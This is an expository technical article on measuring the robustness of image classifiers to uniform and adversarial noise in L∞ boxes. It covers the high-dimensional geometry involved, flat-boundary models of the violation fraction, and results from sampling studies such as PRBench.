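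Bandeira and colleagues prove a bound without assuming that the sum of squares is approximately normal. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent bounded quantities strays far from its mean, to show that a uniform sample lies within half the centre-to-vertex distance of the centre with probability at most e^(−d/128). On CIFAR-10 that is e^(−24), or about 4 in 10^11. The true probability is far smaller, because half the centre-to-vertex distance is 27.7ε, more than sixteen standard deviations below a sample's mean distance from the centre.

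The spread of the angle comes from a theorem in *High Dimensional Space Oddity* (Bar and Pozdnyakov, 2025). The paper shows that the angle between a random direction and the nearest vertex of a cube is close to arccos √(2/π), about 37 degrees. The theorem also covers other independent random changes, and for uniform changes it gives a squared cosine with mean 3/4 and standard deviation 0.27/√d, which produces the last column of the table. A uniform sample from the box points a little more towards a vertex than a random direction does, as expected if the volume favours the directions in which the box extends furthest.

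Bar and Pozdnyakov also find that the blocked share jumps from almost 0% to almost 100% when the radius of the balls grows by a small constant. The same happens with samples from the box. On CIFAR-10, balls of radius 31ε around all 10^925 vertices contain about 0.005% of the box, and balls of radius 33ε contain all but about 0.005%.

These values also depend on the analyst's other choices. Using the 8-bit grid at ε = 8/255 raises the typical length on CIFAR-10 slightly, from 32ε to 33.9ε. The handling of invalid pixel values matters more. For an entirely black MNIST image, cutting the box to the valid range leaves the typical length at 16.2ε, but resetting invalid values reduces it to 11.4ε.

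### Noise of one size

A violation fraction measured in an L∞ box is the error rate under noise of one typical L2 length. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this length is 1.00 (about 32ε) on the pixel scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.008. The box also contains shorter and longer perturbations, but they fill almost none of its volume. If a network misclassified every image in the box whose L2 distance from the original is below 31ε or above 33ε, and no others, it would be wrong on the original image, everything near it and every vertex, but its violation fraction would be about 0.01%.

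To learn about shorter noise, the analyst has to shrink the box. Wegner similarly warns that any method based on random points in a cube neglects both the corners and the interior.

Neglecting the vertices matters because attacks tend to end there. The fast gradient sign method is a one-step attack that computes how the loss, a measure of the network's error, responds to each input value. It then moves every value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss, which leads to a vertex. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, explain that if the loss were linear over the box, each value could be optimized separately, and the best choice for each would be one of its two limits.

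Real losses are not linear, so Moon and colleagues also tested a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps and moves any value that leaves the box back to its limit. When they ran PGD to convergence on a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, most of the resulting noise was at the limits. ImageNet gave similar results. This is weak evidence by itself that the worst points are at vertices, because PGD moves by the sign of the gradient and so tends to push values to their limits anyway. Better evidence comes from their own attack, which searches only the vertices and uses the network's output scores but no gradients. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, it succeeded about as often as PGD, which has full access to the network.

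Later attacks rely on the same observation. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes several that use only the predicted label. One, RayS, starts in the direction of a single vertex and flips the signs of some values. It keeps a new direction if the label changes at a smaller radius. Each candidate is a vertex of some box, and RayS searches for the smallest box that has a violating vertex.

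Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested whether the rest of the box matters for adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. They trained one 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with ordinary PGD attacks, and another with every PGD result moved to a corner of the box. Under a strong attack, the first network classified 50.5% of test images correctly and the second 50.6%, a difference within the variation between training runs. Training on corners alone therefore gave the same robustness, at least for this network and radius.

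The changes also differ in L2 length. Uniform noise has a length of about 0.58ε√d, while the fast gradient sign method reaches the full ε√d. A single gradient step of 1.25ε from a uniform starting point, clipped to the box, has a length of about 0.89ε√d. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the length is 1.74 for the fast gradient sign method and 1.00 for uniform noise. Under the same limit ε, attacks and uniform noise therefore move the image by different distances, and also in different directions.

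Errors at a vertex contribute noticeably to the violation fraction only if they extend inwards to the region where the samples fall, about 32ε from the vertex on CIFAR-10. Whether they extend that far depends on the shape of the decision boundary, not on the geometry of the box. In the simplest case the boundary is flat, and the box first touches it at a vertex as ε grows.

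## What share of an L∞ box lies beyond a flat decision boundary?

A flat decision boundary is simple enough to yield actual numbers. Let δ be the list of changes to the input values. The violating points are those with

w·δ > m,

where w is a list of weights, one per input value, and w·δ is the sum of every change multiplied by its weight. The margin m is the amount by which this sum must rise before the label changes. For a linear classifier with two labels, m is the lead of the original label's score, and each weight says how quickly one input value erodes that lead. With ten labels there are nine such half-spaces, one per rival. The violation fraction is then at least the largest of the nine individual fractions and at most their sum, so the largest one determines it to within a factor of nine.

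### From the vertex to the typical sample

The sum w·δ is largest when every input value moves by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. That point is a vertex, and the sum there is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. The box first touches the boundary when ε‖w‖₁ equals m, so

ε* = m / ‖w‖₁.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi prove this formula and its counterparts for other norms in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018).

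A uniform sample gets nowhere near as far. The changes are independent, with mean zero and variance ε²/3, so w·δ has mean zero and standard deviation ε‖w‖₂/√3, where ‖w‖₂ is the L2 norm of the weights. If no single weight dominates, the sum is approximately normal (Gaussian). A sample violates the property when the sum lies at least z standard deviations above its mean, where z = √3 m/(ε‖w‖₂). Writing the radius as k times ε*, and m as ε*‖w‖₁, gives

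φ(kε*) ≈ 1 − Φ(z), with z = √3 ‖w‖₁ / (k‖w‖₂).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below the normal score z. The share depends only on k and the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which measures how evenly the boundary spreads its weight over the input values. It no longer depends on the margin.

The ratio is largest, at √d, when all the weights have the same size. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) use such a classifier as their running example in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. Their images contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, and those with a vertical line are also slightly brighter throughout. A classifier with equal weights separates them perfectly by total brightness, ignoring the line's direction, and a small change to every pixel is enough to flip its answer.

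For a CIFAR-10 image and equal weights, √3 × √3072 is exactly 96, so z = 96/k.

| Radius | Normal score z | Normal approximation | Refined value | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε* | 96 | 10^-2004 | 0 | 10^-667 |
| 2ε* | 48 | 10^-502 | 10^-547 | 10^-167 |
| 5ε* | 19.2 | 2 × 10^-82 | 2 × 10^-83 | 2 × 10^-27 |
| 10ε* | 9.6 | 4 × 10^-22 | 3.5 × 10^-22 | 2 × 10^-7 |
| 20ε* | 4.8 | 8 × 10^-7 | 8 × 10^-7 | 2.1% |
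| 40ε* | 2.4 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 38% |

At twice the minimal violating radius ε*, an attack that follows the gradient finds a counterexample in one step, but no feasible number of random samples would. The violating fraction of the box reaches 1% at about 41ε*. It keeps rising but stays below 50%, because a half-space that does not contain the original image takes up less than half of any box centered on that image.

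### Where the normal approximation fails

The refined values come from a saddlepoint approximation, which uses the whole distribution of the uniform noise and not only its variance. The normal approximation agrees with it wherever the fraction is large enough for plain sampling to measure. Close to ε* the two differ, because the box is bounded and the true fraction falls to zero at ε*, while the normal approximation stays positive. At 2ε*, the normal approximation is too high by a factor of about 10^45, although this hardly matters in practice.

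Just above ε*, the violating region is a simplex, the d-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, cut from one vertex. With edges of length a₁, …, a_d along the sides of the box, its volume is a₁ × … × a_d / d!. Each edge is (ε‖w‖₁ − m) divided by the absolute weight of its input value. Dividing by the volume of the box gives

φ(ε) = (ε‖w‖₁ − m)^d / (d! × (2ε)^d × |w₁| × … × |w_d|).

The formula is exact until one of the edges becomes longer than the side of the box. With two input values, equal weights and k = 2, it gives 1/8, the share of a square covered by a triangle whose legs are half as long as the square's sides. With 3,072 equal weights, it stops being exact at a radius 0.065% above ε*, where the fraction is 1/3072!, or about 10^-9381.

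For larger radii, the simplex extends beyond the box, so the formula counts volume outside it. Marichal and Mossinghoff (2008), in *Slices, slabs, and sections of the unit hypercube*, correct this by inclusion and exclusion. They subtract a smaller simplex for each neighbouring vertex on the violating side, add back what they have subtracted twice, and continue through the other vertices. Barrow and Smith published the general formula in 1979. *Shallow sections of the hypercube* (2021) uses their result to show that a similar formula, for the area of the cut itself, also needs only the vertices on one side of the boundary. The sum can still have nearly 2^d terms, with alternating signs that almost cancel.

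Pólya's dissertation of 1912 offers a more practical way, which Marichal and Mossinghoff also derive. He studied the part of a cube between two parallel planes, and expressed its volume as a single integral, whatever the dimension. The violating half-space and its mirror image are what remains outside such a slab, so

φ(ε) = 1/2 − (1/π) ∫₀^∞ (sin(mx/ε)/x) × ∏ᵢ (sin(wᵢx)/(wᵢx)) dx.

A computer can evaluate this for any list of weights, but in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, subtracting the integral from 1/2 loses fractions below about 10^-16 to rounding error.

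Hoeffding's inequality, which the previous section used for the length of a sample, gives a guaranteed upper limit for every d and every set of weights:

φ(ε) ≤ exp(−m² / (2ε²‖w‖₂²)) = exp(−z²/6).

This is far above the true value because the inequality covers any independent noise between −ε and ε, including noise that takes only the values ±ε and so has three times the variance of uniform noise. For uniform noise, the average of e^(tδ) for one input value is sinh(tε)/(tε), which is at most e^(t²ε²/6), and the same proof then gives the sharper bound φ(ε) ≤ exp(−z²/2). At k = 2 this bound is 10^-500, so the tiny value in the table does not depend on an approximation. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration on General Domains* (Hinrichs, Prochno and Ullrich, 2018) relies on a known result that every linear function of a uniform sample from an Lp ball has similar normal-like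 tails when p is at least 2.

The approximation also fails when a few weights dominate. If only one weight is nonzero, the sum is uniform instead of normal, and the approximation gives 4% at ε*, where the true fraction is zero. With five equal weights, one for each input of a network the size of ACAS Xu, the approximation is already good, giving 2.6% at 2ε* where the exact value is 2.5%.

### How fast the fraction grows

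When the radius doubles from 20ε* to 40ε*, the fraction rises from 8 × 10^-7 to 0.8%, a factor of 10,000. Doubling the radius from 10ε* to 20ε* raises the fraction by a factor of 2 × 10^15, while doubling it from 40ε* to 80ε* raises the fraction by a factor of only 14.

The growth rate in the normal approximation follows from the fact that z is proportional to 1/ε. Let g be the percentage by which the fraction rises when the radius rises by a small step, per percent of radius. Differentiating ln(1 − Φ(z)) gives

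g = z × n(z) / (1 − Φ(z)),

where n(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. For positive z, this lies between z² and z² + 1. At 10ε* the growth rate is about 93, at 20ε* it is 24, and at 40ε* it is 6.6. None of these is close to 3,072, the exponent with which the ball's volume grows. When the radius doubles from 20ε* to 40ε*, the violating volume grows by a factor of 10^929, against 10^925 for the ball. Growth rates above d occur only close to the vertex. In the range where the simplex formula is exact, the rate is d/(k − 1), which exceeds four million.

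For a flat boundary, g depends only on z, and z follows from the fraction, so we can convert a fraction at one radius to another radius. A fraction of 0.1% at radius 0.1 corresponds to z = 3.09. Since z falls to 2.81 at radius 0.11 and rises to 3.43 at radius 0.09, the fractions there are about 0.25% and 0.03%. In high dimensions, the geometry of the balls alone permits almost any fraction at these two radii. Assuming a flat boundary with many comparable weights leaves a single fraction at each radius, which is the same for MNIST and ImageNet.

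### A boundary that depends on one pixel

At the other extreme, the boundary depends on a single input value. Franceschi and colleagues mention this case as one where the problem is effectively one-dimensional. The violation then occurs when this value moves by more than ε* in one direction, while all the others may do as they like. The value is uniform between −kε* and kε*, so

φ(kε*) = (1 − 1/k)/2,

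which is 25% at k = 2. Boundaries that use s input values equally lie between the two extremes. Input values with zero weight play no role, and *A Discrete Radon Transform Based on the Area of Cube-Plane Intersection* (2026) gives the exact volume formula in a form that leaves them out.

| Input values with equal weight | φ at 2ε* | φ at 20ε* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 45% |
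| 10 | 0.25% | 39% |
| 100 | 10^-19 | 19% |
| 3,072 | 10^-547 | 0.00008% |

Every row describes a network on CIFAR-10 images with its nearest violation at the same distance, so a verifier returns the same answer for all of them at any given radius. The radius and the distance to the nearest violation therefore do not determine the violation fraction, even if the boundary is perfectly flat and the norm is fixed.

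For unequal weights, the square of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ acts as an effective number of input values. It is 1 for the one-pixel boundary and d for equal weights. Franceschi and colleagues prove that for a random direction w, the ratio approaches √(2d/π) as d grows. The effective number is then about 64% of d, or 1,956 for CIFAR-10. Compared with equal weights, this raises the fraction of the box beyond the boundary from 8 × 10^-7 to 6 × 10^-5 at 20ε*, and from 4 × 10^-22 to about 10^-14 at 10ε*.

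### Cutting the box to the valid pixel range

The calculations so far use the full box. On dark images, cutting the box down to valid pixel values and resetting invalid values change the share beyond the boundary in different ways.

If the analyst cuts the box to the valid range, a black pixel can only become brighter. Its change is uniform between 0 and ε, with mean ε/2 and variance ε²/12 instead of ε²/3. The mean of w·δ therefore shifts from zero to (ε/2) × S, where S is the sum of the weights on the black pixels. White pixels can only become darker, so their weights count negatively in S. Write W for the sum of the squared weights on the black and white pixels, and V for the same sum over the pixels whose range stays complete. The normal score becomes

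z = (m − εS/2) / (ε√(W/12 + V/3)).

If the analyst instead clamps the samples, resetting invalid values to the nearest valid one, a black pixel changes in only half of them. Its mean change is then ε/4 instead of ε/2, and the variance is 5ε²/48 instead of ε²/12.

For an all-black MNIST image, the size of the effect depends on the signs of the weights. The table shows two boundaries, both with 784 weights of equal size.

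| Treatment of invalid values | All weights positive, radius 2ε* | Half the weights negative, radius at which the full box gives 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Full box | 10^-141 | 1% |
| Clamping | 10^-90 | 0.0016% |
| Cut box | 50% | 0.00016% |

In the first case, the boundary depends on total brightness, and noise on a black image adds brightness. At 2ε*, the average shift in the cut box equals the margin, so half of the samples violate the property. With clamping, this happens only at 4ε*. In the second case, the shifts cancel, S is zero, and the only effect is that the noise varies less. Cutting then halves the standard deviation, which doubles the normal score.

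Cutting the box can also move the nearest violation farther away. Reaching the vertex in the formula for ε* requires darkening the pixels with negative weights, which is impossible if they are already black. In the second case ε* doubles. If all the weights were negative, an entirely black image would have no violation at any radius.

Real digits lie somewhere between these cases, and the weights on the background pixels are unlikely to behave like a random draw. Franceschi and colleagues found a sign of this when they added Gaussian noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet images and measured how much the network VGG-19 tolerated. Their formula, which assumes a randomly oriented boundary, held approximately, but images with many white pixels sometimes tolerated more noise than the formula's upper limit. The proposed explanation is that white pixels often belong to the background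 and are therefore correlated with the boundary's orientation.

### Are real decision boundaries flat?

A flat boundary is a common assumption. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) notes that several studies use it to explain the effects of random and adversarial noise, and begins its own analysis with it. The assumption is exact for linear classifiers but needs evidence for deep networks.

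Franceschi and colleagues require only that the boundary near an image fits between two parallel planes, at (1 − γ) and (1 + γ) times the distance to the nearest violation. Two-dimensional cross-sections of the boundary of CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, along random directions show very little curvature. For various norms, Franceschi and colleagues also searched for the radius at which 1.5% of uniform samples change VGG-19's label, using 200 ImageNet images. A formula whose single constant was fitted on a linear MNIST classifier also predicted these radii well. Rounding pixel values acts much like adding uniform noise in an L∞ box, and a related formula predicted how coarsely the pixel values of 8,000 ImageNet images can be rounded before VGG-19 changes its label. Most images kept their label with only 3 bits.

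This supports using flatness to estimate the radius, but it is a weaker test of the fraction. For ImageNet and the L∞ box, the fitted formula puts the 1.5% radius at about 158ε*, while the half-space model with a random direction w puts it at 247ε*. At 158ε*, the half-space model predicts a fraction of only about 0.03%. The gap would disappear if the weights were concentrated on the equivalent of 39,000 of the 150,528 input values. Curvature or an attack that overestimated ε* could also explain it, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. The sandwich condition also constrains the fraction only loosely. With γ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and equal weights, the fraction at 20ε* can be anything from 6 × 10^-8 to 8 × 10^-6.

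The MNIST experiments by Fawzi and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison, though they use L2 noise of fixed length instead of a box. The researchers trained classifiers to tell the digit 4 from the digit 5, then measured the average distance to the nearest violation their attack found and the average noise length at which 1% of samples fail. For a flat boundary in 784 dimensions, the noise length should be √784/2.33, or 12.0, times the distance. The measured ratio is 12.1 for a linear classifier, 11.3 for a quadratic one and 10.5 for a cubic one, so moderately curved boundaries come close to the flat prediction. Fawzi and colleagues left out support vector machines with a radial kernel, which are more flexible, because these often give one label only small pockets of the space. For images with the other label, the fraction of samples that fail may then never reach 1%.

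How flat a boundary has to be depends on the dimension. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that the prediction for a flat boundary still holds if the distance to the boundary, divided by the boundary's radius of curvature, is at most 0.2/d, and less if the result is to hold with high probability. To meet the 0.2/d limit on CIFAR-10, the radius of curvature must be at least 15,360 times the distance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they report that their estimates are very accurate for deep networks. The condition depends on d because noise that reaches a flat boundary is typically about √d times as long as the shortest path to it, and the boundary's departure from a plane grows with the square of that length.

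Curvature can change the violation fraction by several orders of magnitude. For the equal-weights boundary on CIFAR-10, a random sample at 20ε* lies about 11.5 times as far from the image as the nearest point on the boundary. If the boundary bends equally in all directions, with a radius of curvature 100 times the distance from the image to the boundary, it has shifted by two thirds of that distance at the sample's position. If it bends towards the image, z drops from 4.8 to 1.6 and the fraction rises from 8 × 10^-7 to 5%. If it bends away, z rises to 8 and the fraction falls to 6 × 10^-16. Cross-sections close to the image would hardly show such a bend. The effect is much smaller if the boundary bends in only a few of the 3,071 available directions, because the effect on random noise depends on the average curvature.

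The most direct evidence against flatness comes from Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained networks to separate pairs of Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 classes, used pretrained networks for ImageNet, and ran a gradient-based attack on each image. In the median pair of classes, the attack succeeded on about 53% of the Fashion-MNIST images and about 90% of the CIFAR-10 images. For each successfully attacked image, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from L2 balls with radii up to ten times the size of the smallest successful attack. They prove that with a flat boundary at distance a, the violation fraction in an L2 ball of radius r is at most ½(1 − a²/r²)^(d/2). The table covers only successfully attacked images and compares the share misclassified at least once under random noise with the most that a flat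 boundary allows. The limits follow from their theorem, and the 99% from the normal approximation.

| Images | Ball radius relative to the attack | Flat boundary | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing, d = 784) | 5 times | at most 0.01% | 13% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 times | about 99% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 times | practically none | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 times | at most 0.02% | 41% |
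| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 10 times | practically none | 2.5% |

Sutton and colleagues emphasize that random noise rarely causes the errors that an attack finds easily, and the table supports this. But on CIFAR-10, at ten times the attack length, failures are still about 2,000 times as common as a flat boundary allows. This may be partly because the attacks did not find the nearest violation. On CIFAR-10, an attack about 1.7 times too long would explain a failure at the largest radius. On ImageNet, it would have to be about 12 times too long, which is harder to believe, though this concerns only one image in forty.

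On Fashion-MNIST at ten times the attack length, by contrast, only 57% of the images failed, although a flat boundary predicts that nearly all should. An attack that was too long cannot explain this, because it would make the flat prediction even higher. If the noise was added without clipping, the boundary must bend away from many of these images, or the violating region must end shortly beyond it. At half that radius on the same dataset, far more images failed than a flat boundary allows. The deviations from flatness therefore go in both directions and differ from image to image, so no single correction to the half-space formula would remove them.

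## What have measurements at several radii shown on image networks?

Decision boundaries curve in different directions on different images, so researchers have to measure how the violation fraction changes with the radius. Webb and colleagues drew the first detailed curves in 2018, using multilevel splitting, the method described in the first section. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and estimated the fraction for ten test images at a series of L∞ box sizes. Where violations were common enough, they also estimated it from 5 billion plain samples, which took about 20 minutes per estimate, compared with a few minutes for multilevel splitting. For CIFAR-100, they used a DenseNet, a deep convolutional network with about two million parameters, and drew only 5 million plain samples per estimate.

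The violation fraction falls smoothly as the box shrinks, from values that plain sampling can measure to values far too small for it. An isolated pocket of violations would make the fraction rise as the box shrinks towards the pocket, but the curves show no such rise.

A given violation fraction occurs at a smaller box size on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Webb and colleagues say this is because misclassified images on CIFAR-10 usually look more like the original. If the boundary is flat, the radius at a fixed fraction is proportional to the image's L2 distance from the boundary, whatever the input dimension, so the result suggests that CIFAR-10 images lie closer to the boundary.

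The estimates at the far end of each curve depend on how thoroughly the random moves explore the box. On MNIST, 250 moves per round gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy, while CIFAR-10 needed more. Thirty repeated runs gave almost identical estimates, which rules out large random errors, but the runs would all share the same bias if they explored too slowly.

### Averages over many images

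Two newer studies average over whole test sets. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 229 networks on seven datasets at four radii. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four networks on three datasets, with both standard kinds of noise and noise learned by a separate model. Both report the share of noisy copies that keep the correct label, averaged over the images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The figures below are one minus this share, which is the average violation fraction when the noise is uniform.

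Average fractions rise more slowly with the radius than the fraction for a typical single image. For a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer convolutional network) on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found average fractions of 0.29% at ε = 4/255, 0.70% at 8/255 and 2.74% at 16/255. If all images had the same flat boundary at the same distance, the 0.70% at 8/255 would grow to about 11% at 16/255. The average grows less because a few images are so close to a boundary that their fractions are already high and cannot rise much further, while most are so far away that they still contribute almost nothing.

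In PRBench, violations are spread unevenly across images. For a ResNet-18 with standard training, the average violation fraction at 8/255 is 2.4%. On about 90% of the images, at most 1% of the samples violate the property, and on 5% of the images more than 10% do. The 5% of images with the most violations therefore account for at least about 40% of the average.

### The smallest fraction a sample can detect

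If N plain samples contain no violation, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that φ is below about 3/N, by the rule in the first section.

Zhang and colleagues draw 100 samples per image, so finding no violations only shows that the fraction is below about 3%. The samples cannot reliably distinguish an image with a fraction of 0.1%, which gives no violations nine times out of ten, from one with a fraction of 10^-30, which in practice never gives any. The benchmark also counts the images with a fraction of at most 1%, which with 100 samples means at most one violation. An image with a true fraction of 3% meets this threshold about one time in five.

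The average over all images is more precise because it pools nearly a million samples. It can distinguish 0.4% from 0.5%, but it can't rank the many images on which no sample failed. At small radii, it mostly reflects how many images are unusually fragile.

The sampling floor, the smallest detectable fraction, also limits the radii at which a measurement is informative. The table gives this floor and the resulting range of radii, expressed as the ratio of the radius where φ is 10% to the radius where φ reaches the floor. These ratios assume a flat boundary with many comparable weights.

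| Measurement on one image | Smallest detectable fraction | Ratio of largest to smallest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 samples (PRBench) | 3% | 1.5 |
| 5 million samples (Webb and colleagues, CIFAR-100) | 6 × 10^-7 | 3.8 |
| 5 billion samples (Webb and colleagues, MNIST and CIFAR-10) | 6 × 10^-10 | 4.7 |
| Multilevel splitting with a cut-off of exp(−250) | 10^-109 | 17 |

Drawing 50 million times as many samples only about triples the range, because the fraction falls so steeply that each reduction in radius requires far more samples than the last.

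Even multilevel splitting cannot measure violation fractions close to the minimal violating radius. For an MNIST boundary with 784 equal weights, the fraction at twice that radius is about 10^-141, and Webb and colleagues' procedure would return zero.

The studies also differ in how much of the fraction's range their radii cover. PRBench measures CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, 0.08, 0.1 and 0.12, and the average fraction for the standard ResNet-18 rises from 2.4% to 53% over these radii. The ResNet-18 trained on PGD attacks reaches only 5.2% at the largest radius. For MNIST, Zhang and colleagues raised the radii to between 0.3 and 0.45, explaining that the task is easier and needs a larger limit, particularly for random noise. Wang and colleagues' uniform measurements on CIFAR-10, from 4/255 to 16/255, stay below 3% for their ResNet-18, so they cover only the low end of the range.

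### Does training help?

Training can appear to improve or worsen a network depending on the measurement radius. Webb and colleagues showed this with a small convolutional network for MNIST. They trained it in the standard way for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), then for another 100 with Wong and Kolter's method, which bounds the network's possible outputs for all images inside an L∞ box and trains it to keep the correct label even in the worst case within those bounds. The radius of the training box grew from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 50 of the second 100 epochs.

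During the second phase, Webb and colleagues repeatedly estimated the violation fraction for 50 test images at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and plotted the median with the same cut-off of exp(−250). At 0.1, most images already had a negligible fraction before the robust training began. At 0.2, the training clearly lowered the fraction. At 0.3, the fraction began to rise again after about 20 epochs.

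An analyst who measured only at 0.1 would conclude that the training was hardly necessary, one who measured only at 0.2 that it worked, and one who measured only at 0.3 that it eventually did harm. The three results are compatible because the boxes contain almost entirely separate sets of images. The training box never extended beyond 0.1, and it was still smaller than that when the violation fraction at 0.3 began to rise. The experiment covers one small network and 50 images, so it is better evidence that such reversals can happen than that they are common.

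Webb and colleagues also compared their estimates with Wong and Kolter's certificates, which prove that an image's box contains no violation. The share of images with a certificate is a lower limit on the share that are robust, and the share with an estimated violation fraction below exp(−250) is an upper limit. The certificates took too much memory to compute at radii 0.2 and 0.3, and at 0.1 before epoch 32. Sampling still worked in these cases, so it was the only source of information at the two larger radii.

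PRBench compares many more training methods. The table gives the average violation fraction for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise. Two of the methods add random noise to the training images. CVaR training draws 20 noisy copies of each image and concentrates on those with the highest loss. PGD training uses attacked images, and AT-PR runs several attacks and trains on the attacked image surrounded by the largest region of errors.

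| Training | Accuracy without noise | φ at 8/255 | φ at 0.08 | φ at 0.1 | φ at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 2.4% | 23.8% | 38.4% | 52.9% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.9% | 9.1% | 17.7% | 29.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 0.6% | 3.8% | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 1.3% | 12.3% | 21.4% | 31.7% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 3.4% | 5.2% |

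The standard network's 52.9% is more than a single flat boundary could produce, so several rival labels or curved boundaries must contribute.

At 8/255, the radius that Zhang and colleagues used for training, every method except standard training has a violation fraction below 1.4%. On the usual scale, where 100% means that no sample changes the label, the six methods in the benchmark that train on attacked images in the conventional way score between 99.3% and 99.6%. For the transformer network DeiT-S, five such methods score between 99.6% and 99.7%, although their accuracy without noise ranges from 79.5% to 88.2%. Differences this small are little help in choosing a network. At a radius of 0.12, uniform-noise and PGD training differ by 24 points.

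Zhang and colleagues conclude that training against attacks also protects against random noise, and suggest that there may be little practical need for methods designed specifically for random noise. The table supports this at the larger radii, but it omits images that the networks misclassify before any noise is added. Multiplying accuracy without noise by the share of samples that keep their label gives the share of all test cases that are correct both before and after noise. At 8/255, this share is 92.6% for the standard network and 83.5% for the PGD-trained one. At 0.08, the PGD-trained network has the higher share, 82.1% compared with 72.3%.

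A network trained on Gaussian noise has 89.8% accuracy at a noise level of 0.08, well above the PGD-trained network. The two become equal at 0.12, where both have about 79.5%. If random noise of up to 0.1 is the only concern, the network trained on noise would make fewer errors. But networks trained on random noise have near-zero accuracy under strong attacks.

Whether misclassified images are left out is easy to miss. Zhang and colleagues found that the published code for CVaR training included these images when it counted how many passed a given threshold, and they corrected this for their comparison. They also combine several measures, including the violation fraction at 0.08, into a single score for each training method, so the overall ranking depends partly on that radius.

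### Gaussian noise at the same radius

PRBench repeats the measurement with Gaussian noise and heavier-tailed Laplace noise, both confined to the same box. For the standard ResNet-18 at radius 0.12, the share of violating samples is 53% with uniform noise, 69% with Gaussian noise and 70% with Laplace noise. Comparisons across radii suggest a simpler explanation than a special sensitivity to Gaussian noise.

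| Training | Violations with Gaussian noise at 0.08 | Violations with uniform noise at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.1% | 38.4% |
| Uniform noise | 17.5% | 17.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| PGD | 3.3% | 3.4% |

The two columns agree to within 0.3 points for all four networks, so Gaussian noise does about as much damage as uniform noise in a box 25% larger. This would be expected if the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation equal to the radius and values outside the box are clipped to its limits. The typical change to an input value is then 0.72ε, against 0.58ε for uniform noise, a ratio of 1.24. On this reading, the damage depends on the size of the noise and hardly at all on the shape of its distribution, so two studies that report the same ε but use different noise are effectively measuring at different radii.

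### Rankings that change with the radius

PRBench also includes transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. The table compares three of them, after standard training, on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise.

| Network | Accuracy without noise | φ at 8/255 | φ at 0.08 | φ at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (86 million parameters) | 98.3% | 1.08% | 7.6% | 18.3% |
| DeiT-S (22 million) | 97.3% | 1.09% | 7.1% | 16.4% |
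| ViT-S (22 million) | 95.1% | 1.17% | 6.9% | 14.1% |

ViT-B ranks first at 8/255 and last at 0.12, while ViT-S moves from last to first. The networks differ by at most 0.09 points at 8/255, so they are better described as equal there, with a clear order emerging as the radius grows. If the images that each network misclassifies without noise are included, the order changes at a larger radius. ViT-B is then still ahead of ViT-S at 0.1, with 86.1% of cases correct against 85.3%, but falls behind at 0.12, with 80.3% against 81.7%.

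A similar reversal appears under the learned noise that Wang and colleagues use. They want a cautious estimate for cases where the real noise distribution is unknown. A small model uses a classifier's features of the image to produce a mixture of Gaussian distributions with 128 or 256 dimensions. It draws noise from this mixture, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, and squeezes it into the box. They train the model to reduce the lead of the correct label. The resulting error rate is not a share of the box's volume, because the samples are far from uniform, but it can be measured at several radii in the same way.

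The learned noise makes the differences between networks easier to see. At 16/255 on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs with 200 labels, uniform noise causes error rates of 3.8% to 4.8% on the four networks, while learned noise causes 35.5% to 46.8%. Learned noise is still much weaker than an attack. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the PGD attack changes the label of 65% of images, while learned noise causes about 3% errors and uniform noise 0.29%. At 16/255 PGD succeeds on practically every image, so it can no longer distinguish networks, while uniform noise is only beginning to distinguish them.

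On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues fitted the noise model to each network at 16/255 and then tested it at four radii.

| Network | Errors at 4/255 | Errors at 8/255 | Errors at 16/255 | Errors at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.3% | 15.9% | 41.4% | 72.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.0% | 15.5% | 41.1% | 72.5% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 5.9% | 17.8% | 41.2% | 71.7% |
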